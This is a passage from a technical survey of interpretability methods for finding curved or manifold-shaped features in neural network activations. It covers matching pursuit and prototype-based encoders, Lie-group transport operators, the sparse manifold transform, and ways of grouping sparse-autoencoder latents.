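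Matching pursuit suits hierarchies in which parent and child directions are orthogonal but siblings overlap. Let p be a unit parent direction and c₁ and c₂ unit child directions with a cosine of 0.6 between them. The activation p + 2c₁ has dot products of 2 with c₁, 1.2 with c₂ and 1 with p. An encoder that keeps the two largest dot products would choose both children and miss the parent. Matching pursuit picks c₁ and subtracts 2c₁, which leaves dot products of 1 with p and 0 with c₂, so it picks p next.

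Costa and colleagues tested this on 20 synthetic features, eleven parents and nine children. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided it but introduced negative correlations between siblings. Matching pursuit recovered the dictionary exactly when siblings had a correlation of 0 or 0.3, and partly at 0.6. At 0.9 it kept parents and children separate but lost the similarity between siblings. The test involved no superposition, because the 20 features had 20 dimensions. Its data also have the structure the method assumes.

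On activations from four vision models, matching pursuit explained more variance than the other SAEs at the same number of active latents. Researchers can also change that number after training, because each additional latent lowers the error or leaves it unchanged. A TopK SAE often gets worse when it uses more latents than it did in training. On CLIP, which embeds images and captions in a shared space, standard SAEs mostly learned latents that respond to only images or only captions, while matching pursuit found more that respond to both.

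The evidence for language models is weaker. Costa and colleagues ran only preliminary experiments on a four-layer model trained on children's stories, and mainly measured reconstruction and overlap between latents. *Shaped SAEs* (2026), citing work by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, reports that sequential selection improves reconstruction on language-model activations but has not improved absorption or probing with a few latents. This is disappointing because the synthetic results looked best on absorption. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) suggests that sequential selection may also cause the encoder to learn duplicates of strong features to fit noise.

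### Distance to a prototype

Some features differ in distance from the origin as well as in direction. A cluster of activations close to the origin may have other clusters around and beyond it, and then no flat boundary isolates it. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, designed an encoder called SpaDE for such cases. Each latent has a prototype W_i, a point in activation space, and the code is

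z = sparsemax(−λd), with d_i = ‖x − W_i‖²

Sparsemax subtracts a common threshold from all the scores and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the code sums to 1. With λ = 1 and squared distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 2, the threshold is −0.7 and the code is (0.6, 0.4, 0). With λ = 10, only the nearest prototype stays active.

On two-dimensional clusters, no ReLU latent detected the hard-to-separate cluster with an F1 above 0.5, while SpaDE reached 1. In a second test, on clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, whereas SpaDE used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters. On activations of the vision model DINOv2 for ten classes of images, SpaDE's best latents also had the highest F1 scores, reaching 1 for classes such as gas pumps.

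The ten classes, like the clusters, are mutually exclusive, and Hindupur and colleagues say that they focus on such concepts. SpaDE's design depends on this exclusivity more than the results suggest. Because the code sums to 1, the reconstruction is a weighted average of decoder vectors plus an offset. SpaDE therefore has the same difficulty as a mixture of factor analyzers when an input is the sum of several features. It also tiles clusters instead of giving coordinates inside them, and Hindupur and colleagues warn that strong sparsity can make its latents too specialised.

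### The price of a stronger encoder

The first drawback is extra computation. Matching pursuit with k active latents needs k sequential passes, while a standard encoder needs one. For a bilinear autoencoder, the computation needed to evaluate the loss grows with the square of the number of latents.

Sequential selection also makes each latent's value depend on earlier picks. Take two features of strength 1 whose directions have a cosine of 0.6. Both latents initially have a value of 1.6. If noise slightly favours the first, two steps of matching pursuit give the code (1.6, 0.64), and if it favours the second, they give (0.64, 1.6). Refitting both values after the second pick, as block orthogonal matching pursuit does, would recover the true code, (1, 1). Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the greedy method may work poorly for flat or entangled features.

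A ReLU latent's input is a linear probe of the activation, so a researcher can divide it among the earlier components that wrote to the activation. If two components contribute u and v, the probe's reading is the sum of its readings on each. A bilinear latent multiplies two linear readings, so its value also contains the cross terms (l · u)(r · v) and (l · v)(r · u), which depend on both components. This makes it harder to trace a latent back to earlier components, much as a nonlinear decoder makes it harder to trace the latent's downstream effects.

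The more serious risk is that the encoder detects something the network never uses. The latent x₁x₂ is positive whenever two features have the same sign, and one can define such a latent for any pair of directions, whether or not a later layer compares them. O'Neill and colleagues trace the preference for linear encoders to this worry, but they consider that preference too restrictive because many nonlinear layers produce the activations. Their explanation scores show that the hidden-layer latents follow describable rules, but interventions would be needed to show that GPT-2 uses those latents. Dooms and Gauderis also leave interventions to future work.

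Hindupur and colleagues give the strongest defence of nonlinear encoders. They show that the standard encoders also build in a geometry, through the region where each latent can fire:

| Encoder | Where a latent fires | What this assumes about features |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each feature from the rest |
| TopK | In a set of pyramids | Angle separates features, and all have the same dimension |
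| SpaDE | Near a prototype | Distance separates features |

A linear encoder can therefore miss features that the network has, and a flexible one can report features that the network ignores. But this argument does not show which geometry a given network has. The case for quadratic readings is stronger for some models than for others. Qwen3's feed-forward layers multiply pairs of linear readings, one of them after a nonlinearity, so a bilinear latent resembles something the next layer can compute. Dooms and Gauderis found a reconstruction error about 20% higher on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, which have older designs. They link the difference to how capable the models are, so this result does not show whether the match in architecture matters.

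## Learned transformations in place of dictionary directions

A block or a curved latent records where an activation lies on a feature. A researcher can instead learn how the activation moves when the feature's value changes. If the seven weekdays lie on a ring, rotating by a seventh of a turn moves each day to the next, whatever the feature's strength, which adding a single fixed vector cannot do.

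### Rotations and their generator

Rotating a point x in the plane by an angle θ multiplies it by a matrix R(θ) with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). These rotations form a Lie group, which is a smoothly varying set of transformations where any two in succession make a third and each has an inverse. For a small angle δ, cos δ is about 1 and sin δ about δ, so

R(δ) ≈ I + δJ, where J has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0)

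J is the generator of the group. The vector Jx is x turned by 90°, which is the direction in which x sets off along its circle. Building a rotation by θ from n small steps gives (I + θJ/n)ⁿ, and as n grows this approaches the matrix exponential

expm(θJ) = I + θJ + (θJ)²/2 + (θJ)³/6 + …

Because J² = −I, the series adds up to (cos θ)I + (sin θ)J, which is R(θ). One fixed matrix and one coefficient therefore describe every rotation. The first two terms, I + θJ, are not enough for large angles. For a step of one weekday, they turn the point by 42° instead of 51° and move it 34% farther from the origin.

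A ring with three harmonics works the same way. Its generator has the blocks J, 2J and 3J along the diagonal, so one coefficient moves a point along a curve that spans six dimensions. Other generators produce other motions. If the generator is the identity matrix, for example, a coefficient of c multiplies x by eᶜ, which changes the feature's strength.

### Learning operators from pairs

Culpepper and Olshausen (2009), in *Learning transport operators for image manifolds*, learn such generators from data and call them transport operators. They treat an image as a point with one coordinate per pixel, which changes over time according to dx/dt = Ax. The matrix A is a weighted sum of M learned matrices Ψ_m. Two nearby points on the same path are then related by

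x₁ = expm(Σ_m c_m Ψ_m) x₀ + noise

The coefficients c_m differ from pair to pair, while the operators Ψ_m stay the same. Training minimises

½‖x₁ − expm(Σ_m c_m Ψ_m) x₀‖² + (γ/2) Σ_m ‖Ψ_m‖_F² + ζ‖c‖₁

The L1 penalty favours explaining each pair with few operators, much as an SAE explains an activation with few directions. The Frobenius term stops training from evading that penalty by making the operators large and the coefficients tiny. It also shrinks operators that few pairs use. Training repeats four steps:

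1. Pick a pair of related points.
2. Hold the operators fixed and search for the best coefficients, starting from zero.
3. Hold the coefficients fixed and take one gradient step on the operators.
4. Discard operators whose norm has become negligible.

Culpepper and Olshausen started with nine operators, enough to span all 3 × 3 matrices, and trained them on pairs of nearby points from a sphere. Six shrank to almost nothing. The other three trace circles that together cover the sphere, matching the three generators of rotations in three dimensions. The method also recovered a torus, but it failed to capture the topology of a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no inside or outside, and could only interpolate between the bottle's points piece by piece.

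For video, they trained 16 operators on patches of 11 × 11 pixels and used them to predict patches five frames ahead in a second video. The average signal-to-noise ratio was 7, compared with 5 when they kept only the first two terms of the exponential and 1 when they assumed nothing changed. The training footage came from a camera flying over a landscape, so most of the motion was probably simple translation.

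### Why the exponential is hard to optimise

If A contains a single operator, the derivative of expm(cA) with respect to c is A expm(cA). This formula fails for a sum of operators that do not commute, meaning the order of multiplication matters. Culpepper and Olshausen compute the gradient from an eigendecomposition of A, which they repeat for every pair at every step. The amount of computation grows faster than the square of the number of dimensions.

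The search for coefficients can also stop at a wrong answer. This can happen with two points 100° apart on a ring with three harmonics of equal energy. Gradient descent on the squared distance, starting from zero, turns the first point 27° the wrong way and stops there, because the higher harmonics create a local minimum. With only the first harmonic, the search would find 100°. Culpepper and Olshausen likewise fit the low frequencies of images first. They blur both frames, solve for the coefficients, and start the search on sharper versions from that solution.

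Earlier researchers kept only the first two terms of the matrix exponential's series, which limited them to small changes. Sohl-Dickstein, Wang and Olshausen, in *An unsupervised algorithm for learning Lie group transformations* (2010), note that Miao and Rao used the full exponential to infer coefficients but the linear approximation to learn operators. The 2010 method stores an operator in diagonal form, UΛU⁻¹, so it only has to compute the exponentials of individual numbers.

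In *Learning Identity-Preserving Transformations on Data Manifolds*, Connor, Fallah and Rozell (2021) speed up inference by using an approximation of the exponential that suits GPUs and by soft-thresholding the coefficients after each gradient step. Inference for 100 pairs of 32-dimensional points took 1.67 seconds, compared with 101 seconds for the previous implementation.

### Operators in learned feature spaces

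This method does not suit pixels well, because a simple change in a scene can be a complicated change in pixel values. Connor and Rozell (2019), in *Representing Closed Transformation Paths in Encoded Network Latent Space*, therefore learn the operators in the latent space of an autoencoder. They train the autoencoder, freeze it while they fit the operators, and then fine-tune both together.

One test used pairs of handwritten-digit images in which one image is the other rotated by a further 6°. Only one of the ten operators grew large. Before fine-tuning, it could rotate a digit by about 45° without otherwise changing its appearance, and afterwards it could complete a full turn. In a second test, on motion-capture recordings of a person walking, three of the ten operators remained, and each generated a continuous walking cycle.

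The improvement from fine-tuning is discouraging for interpretability because fine-tuning reshapes the latent space to fit the operators, whereas someone explaining a trained language model has to take its activations as they are. The relevant result is the one at 45°, which suggests that operators fitted to nearby pairs may not extend far around a real ring. The autoencoder had a very small latent space, though, so a larger network might behave better.

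Connor and colleagues removed the need to know how the points in a pair are related. They paired each image with one of its nearest neighbours in the feature space of an ImageNet classifier. On photographs of faces, the resulting operators changed hair colour, skin paleness and smiling.

They also found that an operator can be valid for some inputs but not others. One operator strengthens the curve at the bottom of a digit, which is a natural change for a 3 or a 5 but makes a 1 look like an 8. They therefore trained a network to predict how far each operator can move a given point without changing its class. To test the result, they used the operators to create extra training images for a digit classifier that had only ten examples per class.

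| Extra training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| Standard image distortions (RandAugment) | 87.9% |
| Operators, with the same range everywhere | 70.4% |
| Operators, with a predicted range for each point | 93.6% |

Applying the operators everywhere was worse than not using them. The best result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the range predictor learned from a classifier that used labels.

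Fallah, Helbling and colleagues (2023), in *Manifold Contrastive Learning with Variational Lie Group Operators*, scaled the approach to the 512-dimensional features of ResNet-18, an image network. A second network predicts the coefficients in one pass, as an amortised encoder does. On a small synthetic dataset, training was about 16 times faster with this network than when solving for the coefficients. With up to 128 operators, a linear probe's accuracy on the TinyImageNet dataset rose from 39.7% to 42.8%, but training took 24 hours instead of 9. The operators were again learned together with the image network, so this is evidence that they can improve features, but it doesn't show whether they can describe existing ones.

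Each operator is a square matrix, which makes large activations expensive:

| Space | Dimensions | Entries per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 3 | 9 |
| Autoencoder for faces | 32 | 1,024 |
| Video patches | 121 | 14,641 |
| ResNet-18 features | 512 | 262,144 |
| GPT-2 Small activations | 768 | 589,824 |
| Llama 3.1 8B activations | 4,096 | 16.8 million |

Fallah and colleagues divided the features into segments of 64 and gave each segment its own small matrix, which cut the ResNet-18 figure by a factor of eight and barely affected accuracy. But in a language model, a ring's plane is unlikely to lie within one segment, however the coordinates are divided.

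### Transformations combined with sparse coding

Transport operators relate one point to another, so they do not describe what the first point contains. Chau, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling images with Lie group transformations and sparse coding*, add that part. Their model first builds an image from a sparse code z and a dictionary D, then transforms the result:

x = W R(θ) Wᵀ D z + noise

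Here θ holds a few transformation parameters, the columns of W are learned and orthonormal, and R(θ) rotates pairs of coordinates by whole-number combinations of those parameters. Because these rotations commute, the transformation can be computed with sines and cosines instead of a general matrix exponential.

The test data were 60,000 images made by randomly shifting ten handwritten digits by up to 7 pixels in either direction. With ten dictionary entries and two parameters, the model learned the ten digits and the two directions of shift. Its reconstructions had a signal-to-noise ratio of 28.5, compared with 2.2 for ordinary sparse coding with ten entries, which would need a separate entry for every shifted copy. In another test, the model learned the full 360° rotation even though the training images were rotated by at most 75° either way.

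The advantage is much smaller on ordinary handwritten digits, where the variation does not follow a known transformation. With 100 dictionary entries, the ratios were 16.7 and 15.3. With ten entries, the model learned only nine digits, because it could produce a 1 by squeezing a 0. A flexible transformation can therefore merge two separate features, as a flexible curved decoder can.

The model has two limitations that matter for activations. It averages over a grid of all possible parameter values, so the cost grows exponentially with the number of parameters. It also applies one transformation to the whole image, whereas the weekday in an activation should be able to turn while a colour stays where it is. Each feature would need its own operator A_g, starting point v_g and strength s_g:

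x = Σ_g s_g expm(θ_g A_g) v_g

This is a curved latent whose decoder map is an exponential, and it has the same difficulty in finding θ_g for each input.

### What an operator recovers that a block does not

A block that captures a ring identifies the plane containing it. An operator A gives the direction of change Ax at every point x, and the exponential exp(tA)x traces the path that follows those directions. On the ring, the direction is (0, 1) at the point (1, 0) and (−1, 0) at the point (0, 1). If A generates rotation in that plane alone, it maps every vector into the plane, so it identifies the plane too.

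The coefficient is also easier to interpret than a block's coordinates. Choosing different orthonormal axes for the plane changes every coordinate in the block but leaves J the same apart from its sign, so the angle between two activations is well defined. With several operators, some of this arbitrariness returns. Chau and colleagues found that their rotation and scaling parameters each mixed a little of both, and they point out that such mixtures describe the data equally well.

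An operator doesn't show which points the data occupy. J fits a ring of any radius and doesn't indicate whether the weekday feature is present. But operators can be used to test whether two points lie on the same manifold. Connor and Rozell use learned operators to move one point as close as possible to another, then measure the remaining distance. On two concentric circles, this distance separated pairs on the same circle from pairs on different ones, while Euclidean distance did no better than chance.

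### What activations would have to provide

Training requires pairs of points that differ by a small change in one feature. Video naturally provides such pairs, but two neighbouring activations in a language model usually differ in many features at once. Researchers can construct pairs by changing the day in a fixed sentence, but only for features they already know about.

Such pairs can be too easy to fit. Average activations for the seven weekdays, in a space with thousands of dimensions, are almost certainly linearly independent. Some operator will then map each average exactly to the next around a cycle in any order, even alphabetical, so a perfect fit is not evidence of a ring. The length of the path is more informative, because it should be shorter when the operator maps each day to its neighbour in the week. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) makes a related check without operators and finds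 that the shortest closed tour of the seven averages visits the days in calendar order.

The transformation must also act smoothly and in the same way wherever the operator applies. A range of ages has two ends, but an operator will move a point past either one. Superposition is another problem because an operator acts on the whole activation. If another feature of length 1 has a component of length 0.3 in the weekday plane, rotating that plane by one day moves the other feature by 0.26.

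### Operators for large networks

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no dictionary of learned generators fitted to a language model's activations. The search did not cover large vision models, so such a dictionary may exist for them. Fallah and colleagues mention work by Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) that applies Lie group operators to a pretrained image network, but its purpose was to make the network robust to unfamiliar views. Other successors to transport operators also concern images. For example, *MANGO* (2024) learns groups of operators for image transformations.

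The closest work on language models uses rotations to control behaviour. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a chosen plane, which preserves their length. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) learns a rotation inside a small subspace, partly because a full matrix for every layer would be too large. Neither method learns a dictionary of operators from pairs of related activations.

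Studies of calendar features in language models mostly describe positions in activation space. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) averages activations over questions about weekdays and months. *Spokes, not a Ring* fits a closed curve through such averages and steers by adding vectors.

Operators fitted to the codes of a trained block would have far fewer entries. An operator on a block of size 3 has nine, while one on the full activations of GPT-2 Small has about 590,000. If the block isolates one feature, neighbouring codes also differ only in that feature. Fitting the operator would still require finding pairs that are close along the ring, and any error in the block's subspace would carry over to the operator.

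## The sparse manifold transform

Transport operators are learned from pairs of neighbouring points, without a dictionary. The sparse manifold transform is also learned from neighbours, but it keeps a dictionary of single directions, even when those directions tile a manifold. *The Sparse Manifold Transform* (Chen, Paiton and Olshausen, 2018) addresses a problem with sparse coding on photographs. The learned dictionary elements look like short edges or stripes, each with a horizontal position, a vertical position, an orientation and a scale, so they are points on a four-dimensional manifold. But the dictionary lists them in arbitrary order, so the code doesn't show which ones are similar. Chen, Paiton and Olshausen leave the dictionary unchanged and learn a second linear map that arranges its elements by their geometry.

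### Landmarks and smooth paths

The first step computes a non-negative sparse code α for the input x, by minimising

½‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁, with α ≥ 0

This is close to the loss of a standard SAE, except that an optimisation finds the code for each input. The dictionary has 10 to 20 times as many directions as the input has dimensions, so the directions lie close together.

The second step treats those directions as landmarks, an idea from manifold learning. A smooth manifold looks flat at close range, so a point on it is roughly a weighted average of the landmarks around it. Suppose the code gives weight 0.7 to landmark 3 and 0.3 to landmark 4. If p₃ and p₄ are the positions of these landmarks on some map, the input's position is 0.7p₃ + 0.3p₄. With the landmark positions as the columns of a matrix P, the position of any input is

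β = Pα

The third step chooses P. In a video, things mostly move steadily, so the position at time t should lie halfway between the positions just before and just after. Chen, Paiton and Olshausen therefore minimise the average of ‖Pδ_t‖², where

δ_t = α_t − ½α_{t−1} − ½α_{t+1}

subject to PVPᵀ = I, where V is the average of ααᵀ. Without this whitening constraint, the best solution would be P = 0, which puts everything in one place. The constraint fixes the average size of each row's output and makes different rows uncorrelated, so they can't all repeat the same smooth quantity.

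This problem has an exact solution. Let M be the average of δ_tδ_tᵀ, so that the objective is the trace of PMPᵀ. Writing P = UᵀV^(−1/2) turns the constraint into UᵀU = I. The best columns of U are then the eigenvectors of

V^(−1/2) M V^(−1/2)

with the smallest eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue is the cost of the corresponding row of P. Keeping all the eigenvectors would only whiten the code, so the geometry comes from keeping the smooth rows and dropping the others.

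### Restoring the angle on a tiled ring

Take a ring with three harmonics of equal energy and twelve latents spaced evenly along it, one per month. Exactly one latent is active at a time, and the input moves steadily round the ring, one month per step. Each row of P gives every latent a number. Because the setup looks the same from every month, the best rows are cosine and sine waves around the ring. A wave that completes m cycles costs (1 − cos 30m°)²:

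| Cycles around the ring | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the row | 0 | 0.018 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

The row with no cycles is constant and carries no information. The next two rows give the month's angle by placing month j at (cos 30j°, sin 30j°), up to a common scale, a rotation and a reflection. Arranging the same twelve positions in random order would give an average objective of about 1.6 per row.

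One might hope to read the order from the decoder directions alone, by checking which point the same way. For this ring it works only between immediate neighbours:

| Months apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between decoder directions | 0.46 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.33 |
| Cosine between columns of P | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1 |

The decoder direction for December is as far from February's as from June's. The columns of P put the months in order because they depend on the sequence in which the latents fire. If that sequence were shuffled, every non-constant row would have a loss of 1.5, so the method would not favor calendar order over any other.

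### More than one point at a time

Two coordinates are enough to locate one point on the ring, but an image usually contains several edges at once. If two points of equal strength sit opposite each other, their positions add up to zero, so the pair at 0° and 180° has the same summed coordinates as the pair at 90° and 270°. The rows with two cycles distinguish the pairs, since cos 2θ sums to 2 for the first and −2 for the second.

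Chen, Paiton and Olshausen therefore keep more rows than the manifold's dimension requires. They demonstrate this on a disc with 300 landmarks, training on sequences of points that move along straight lines. The second and third rows of P are ramps in two perpendicular directions, which are enough to locate a single point. With 21 rows, they could recover four points at once, with slight displacement, by searching for a sparse non-negative code that matches β. The number of rows they use grows in proportion to the number of simultaneous points times the logarithm of the number of landmarks.

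### Natural video

For the main experiment, Chen, Paiton and Olshausen used about 53 minutes of video, filmed at 90 frames per second by a person walking across a college campus wearing a head-mounted camera. They trained a 4,000-element dictionary on 20 × 20 pixel patches and reduced the codes to 200 embedding coordinates.

In the paper's example of 80 frames, the latents flicker on and off while the embedding coordinates change gradually. P was fitted to make the coordinates change this way, and the paper shows the result in a picture without measuring it. The reconstructions are more useful evidence. Good approximations of the frames were reconstructed from the 200 coordinates, so the embedding isn't smooth merely because it discarded the content.

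A second check uses the elements' length and orientation, which are not part of the objective. For the 500 elements where they could measure these best, they found the nine nearest neighbours by embedding position and by pixel values. The embedding neighbours were more alike in both length and orientation than the pixel neighbours. This is good evidence that smoothness over time can recover the layout of a dictionary, at least for elements that look like clean edges.

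They also stacked three such layers, each taking the embedding from the layer below as input. Setting two third-layer elements to half strength produced an image with the features shifted to an intermediate position, whereas averaging the two images in pixel space moved the features much less. The evidence for this is a handful of examples.

### Patches without video

Chen, Yun and colleagues (2022), in *Minimalistic Unsupervised Representation Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform*, drop the need for time. Any notion of neighbourhood will do, including closeness in the input space or appearing in the same image. Their main objective is also simpler, because it only asks neighbours i and j to have similar positions:

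minimise Σ ‖Pα_i − Pα_j‖², subject to PVPᵀ = I

Chen, Yun and colleagues give a toy example in which the data points lie on two interleaved spirals in the plane. They scatter landmarks along both spirals and treat two points as neighbours if both are slightly jittered copies of the same original point. Two of the first four rows of P are constant along each spiral, so they identify which spiral a point is on. The other two vary steadily along the spirals and give its position along that spiral.

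For images, the method encodes every 6 × 6 patch and counts patches within a certain distance in the same image as neighbours. It averages the patches' embedded positions over small areas to describe the whole image, then classifies the image by its 30 most similar training images. This reached 99.3% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. GloVe, a method for embedding words, reached 99.0% with each patch treated as a word.

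They compared the transform with SimCLR and VICReg on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour photographs. SimCLR and VICReg train a deep network, here a ResNet-18, to give similar outputs for distorted copies of the same image. Both trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes over the data, while the transform needs one.

| Accuracy (%) | Transform | SimCLR | VICReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original colours | 81.1 | 68.3 | 70.2 |
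| CIFAR-10, greyscale only | 78.9 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-10, colour and greyscale | 83.2 | 85.7 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-10, all colour distortions | – | 90.1 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-100, original colours | 53.2 | 32.4 | 32.6 |
| CIFAR-100, greyscale only | 48.9 | 43.0 | 43.9 |
| CIFAR-100, colour and greyscale | 57.0 | 48.9 | 46.0 |
| CIFAR-100, all colour distortions | – | 63.7 | 65.4 |

The rows with original colours favour the transform, because SimCLR and VICReg rely on colour distortions to learn what to ignore. Chen, Yun and colleagues found no simple way to add the full set of distortions to their method, and the deep networks lead by about 8 points on both datasets when they use it. But with only 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, the transform reached 58.7%, against 28.9% for SimCLR.

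The dictionary contributes less to these results than one might expect. In the CIFAR results above, its elements are 65,536 randomly chosen patches, and a latent is 1 if the input's cosine with the latent's patch passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. In an ablation with 8,192 patches, the codes alone gave 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and whitening them gave 75%. Reducing them to 500 dimensions with PCA, which does not use the neighbour relations between patches, lowered accuracy to 59.9%, while the transform's embedding of the same size raised it to 79.4%. The neighbour relations therefore carry information about the images.

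The same procedure works on words. Chen, Yun and colleagues gave each of 33,474 words its own latent and counted the four words on either side as neighbours. In the resulting embedding, the nearest words to "Seattle" include "Dallas" and "Denver", which rarely appear near it in text but appear in similar contexts. The nearest words they list for "February" are "July", "June" and "September", which are all far from February in the calendar. The example therefore shows that months are grouped together, but not that they are arranged in a ring.

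Co-occurrence can produce a ring, though. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) considers items that occur together at a rate that depends only on their distance around a cycle. It proves that word embeddings built from those statistics arrange the items in Fourier waves, as in the ring of twelve latents.

### Geometry between latents

Tiling preserves the ring in the order in which successive latents activate. Bhalla and colleagues argue that any SAE with good reconstruction must preserve the geometry of the activations in its code, and that the open question is whether the code organises that geometry usefully. Goodfire likewise compares single SAE latents to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant.

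Bhalla and colleagues suggest that when two SAEs trained on the same activations learn different latents, they may be tiling the same manifold in different places. If so, the embeddings for both SAEs should show the same ring, up to a rotation.

With the transform, the SAE still needs twelve latents for the ring and still selects among them on every input. P then has to recover the ring's plane using extra information about which inputs are neighbours, whereas a block's directions span that plane from the start.

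### One map for many manifolds

Chen, Paiton and Olshausen expect their method to extend to a union of several manifolds, but they leave its capacity for others to analyse. The tiled ring suggests what would happen if a second ring, for colours, had its own twelve latents and moved independently at the same speed. The rows with one cycle would then include two for months and two for colours, all with the same objective value. Any rotation of these four rows would be an equally good solution, so a single row could mix months with colours.

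The mixture is harmless if P contains all four rows, because the month latents then lie in one plane of the embedding and the colour latents in a perpendicular plane. But rows enter P in order of smoothness, regardless of which manifold they describe. If colours change faster than months, the months' second and third harmonics may enter before the colours' first. With 200 rows, P could hold at most 100 rings, even if each took only two rows. A dictionary for a language model might contain thousands of features. Each would need a few rows of its own, and we would need a way to identify them.

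In the simplest form of the transform, each input activates only its nearest landmark. This form needs a separate landmark for every combination of features, much as a mixture of factor analyzers needs a separate region. Twelve months and seven weekdays would take 84 landmarks, whereas a sparse code with one active latent for the month and one for the weekday needs only 19 latents. Chen, Yun and colleagues note that a single active landmark becomes less efficient on natural images, where even a small patch can have several parts. The transform therefore depends on a dictionary that has already separated the features.

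### Neighbours in a transformer

Nobody seems to have published work applying the transform to a transformer's activations. The closest work makes the latents themselves smooth, without learning an embedding of them. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) splits an SAE's latents into high-level and low-level parts and encourages the high-level latents to stay similar across neighbouring tokens. These vary more smoothly and contain more information about meaning and context, while quickly changing properties move to the low-level part. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the smoothness follows from the training loss, so the extra information about meaning is the more interesting result.

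Other papers challenge the assumption that latents are independent from one position to the next. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that standard SAEs make this assumption, and instead splits each activation into a part that attention can predict from earlier tokens and a sparse part that is new. For image models, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) connects neighbouring patches in a graph and uses the squared differences between their codes as a prior, the same quantity that Chen, Yun and colleagues minimise. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) connects neurons that are active together and penalises decoder directions that differ sharply between connected neurons.

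Applying the transform to an existing SAE would be simple in principle. One would record the codes over a long text, treat adjacent tokens as neighbours and solve the eigenvalue problem. For 24,576 latents, M and V would each have about 600 million entries, which is manageable.

The main obstacle is the choice of neighbours. A latent for a topic may stay on for hundreds of tokens, so its row has a loss near zero. A month latent fires on one token and is off on the next, so a row that depends on such latents has a loss close to 1.5, the same as in a shuffled sequence. The smoothest rows would therefore describe topic, language and style, and those describing the calendar would rank near the end. Counting all words within a window as neighbours helps, because texts that mention one month often mention another. One could also write sentences that step through the months in order, but that works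 only for a manifold someone already suspects exists.

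## Grouping latents during training or afterwards

The sparse manifold transform learns an arrangement of a dictionary's elements. A more modest goal is to find which latents of a trained SAE belong together. If twelve latents together cover the ring of months, an analyst who can identify them can decode them jointly, plot the result and see the ring. Block dictionaries avoid this search by training latents in groups. The search's success depends on how a standard SAE spreads a manifold over its latents.

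### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways a set of latents can represent a manifold. An SAE captures a manifold if one fixed set of latents, no larger than the dimension of the manifold's subspace, reconstructs every point on it. Otherwise, the SAE tiles the manifold, either by shattering or by dilution.

| | Capture | Shattering | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
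| Latents involved | At most one per dimension | Many | Many |
| Active at one point | The whole set | One or a few | Several, partly redundant |
| Any two latents of the set | Fire together | Exclude each other | Sometimes one, sometimes the other |

They also prove a condition for capture. Suppose the manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace, the dictionary contains k directions that span it, and every pair of distinct directions in the whole dictionary has a cosine below 1/(2k − 1). If the SAE reconstructs the manifold well, an ideal encoder puts almost all of the code on those k latents. Any other code for the same point would differ from this one by a code that the dictionary maps almost to zero, and the low cosines limit which codes it can map there.

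The theorem assumes that the dictionary already contains the right directions. It also sets a strict limit on cosines, which is 0.33 for a plain ring and 0.09 for a ring with three harmonics. Engels and colleagues found about 2,700 clusters of latents linked by cosines of at least 0.5 in an SAE for Mistral 7B, so the theorem does not apply to that dictionary.

Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic activations from 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, with four manifolds present in each activation. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, varying the number active per input from 3 to 25. For each manifold, they picked the few decoder directions that best explain its true contribution, removed all other latents from the code, and measured how much of the contribution the remaining latents reconstructed. This score was highest at about four active latents. With more active latents, the SAEs showed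 dilution, meaning that several redundant latents fired at each point.

The peak at four active latents is odd, because four of these manifolds together span ten or eleven dimensions on average, and four latents are too few to locate a point on each. The firing patterns separate the manifolds most cleanly at 8 to 16 active latents, which fits the number of dimensions better. The 48 subspaces also have only 126 dimensions in total, so the test does not involve superposition as Bhalla and colleagues define it.

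They then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and applied the same measure to activations from sentence templates in which only an age, a date or a temperature varies. The explained variance kept rising as they added latents, and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the dimension of each manifold's subspace. They conclude that these SAEs dilute manifolds. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that fire on years with a particular last digit and others that fire on a particular decade.

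Some of the extra latents may not describe the manifold. Changing a temperature from 61 to 62 also changes the number in the input, and an SAE may have latents for particular numbers. The last digit and the decade could likewise be two separate features rather than pieces of one curve. The evidence against compact capture is good, but it is less clear how many of the latents belong to the manifold.

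### Grouping by decoder direction

Engels and colleagues published an early grouping method. They reason that a wide SAE will cover a ring with many latents, so neighbours on the ring have similar decoder directions. They link each pair of latents whose decoder directions have a cosine that reaches a threshold, and treat each connected set as a cluster. Latents on opposite sides of a ring have a cosine of −1, but a chain of neighbours still connects them. To inspect a cluster, they set all other latents to zero and run PCA on the resulting reconstruction.

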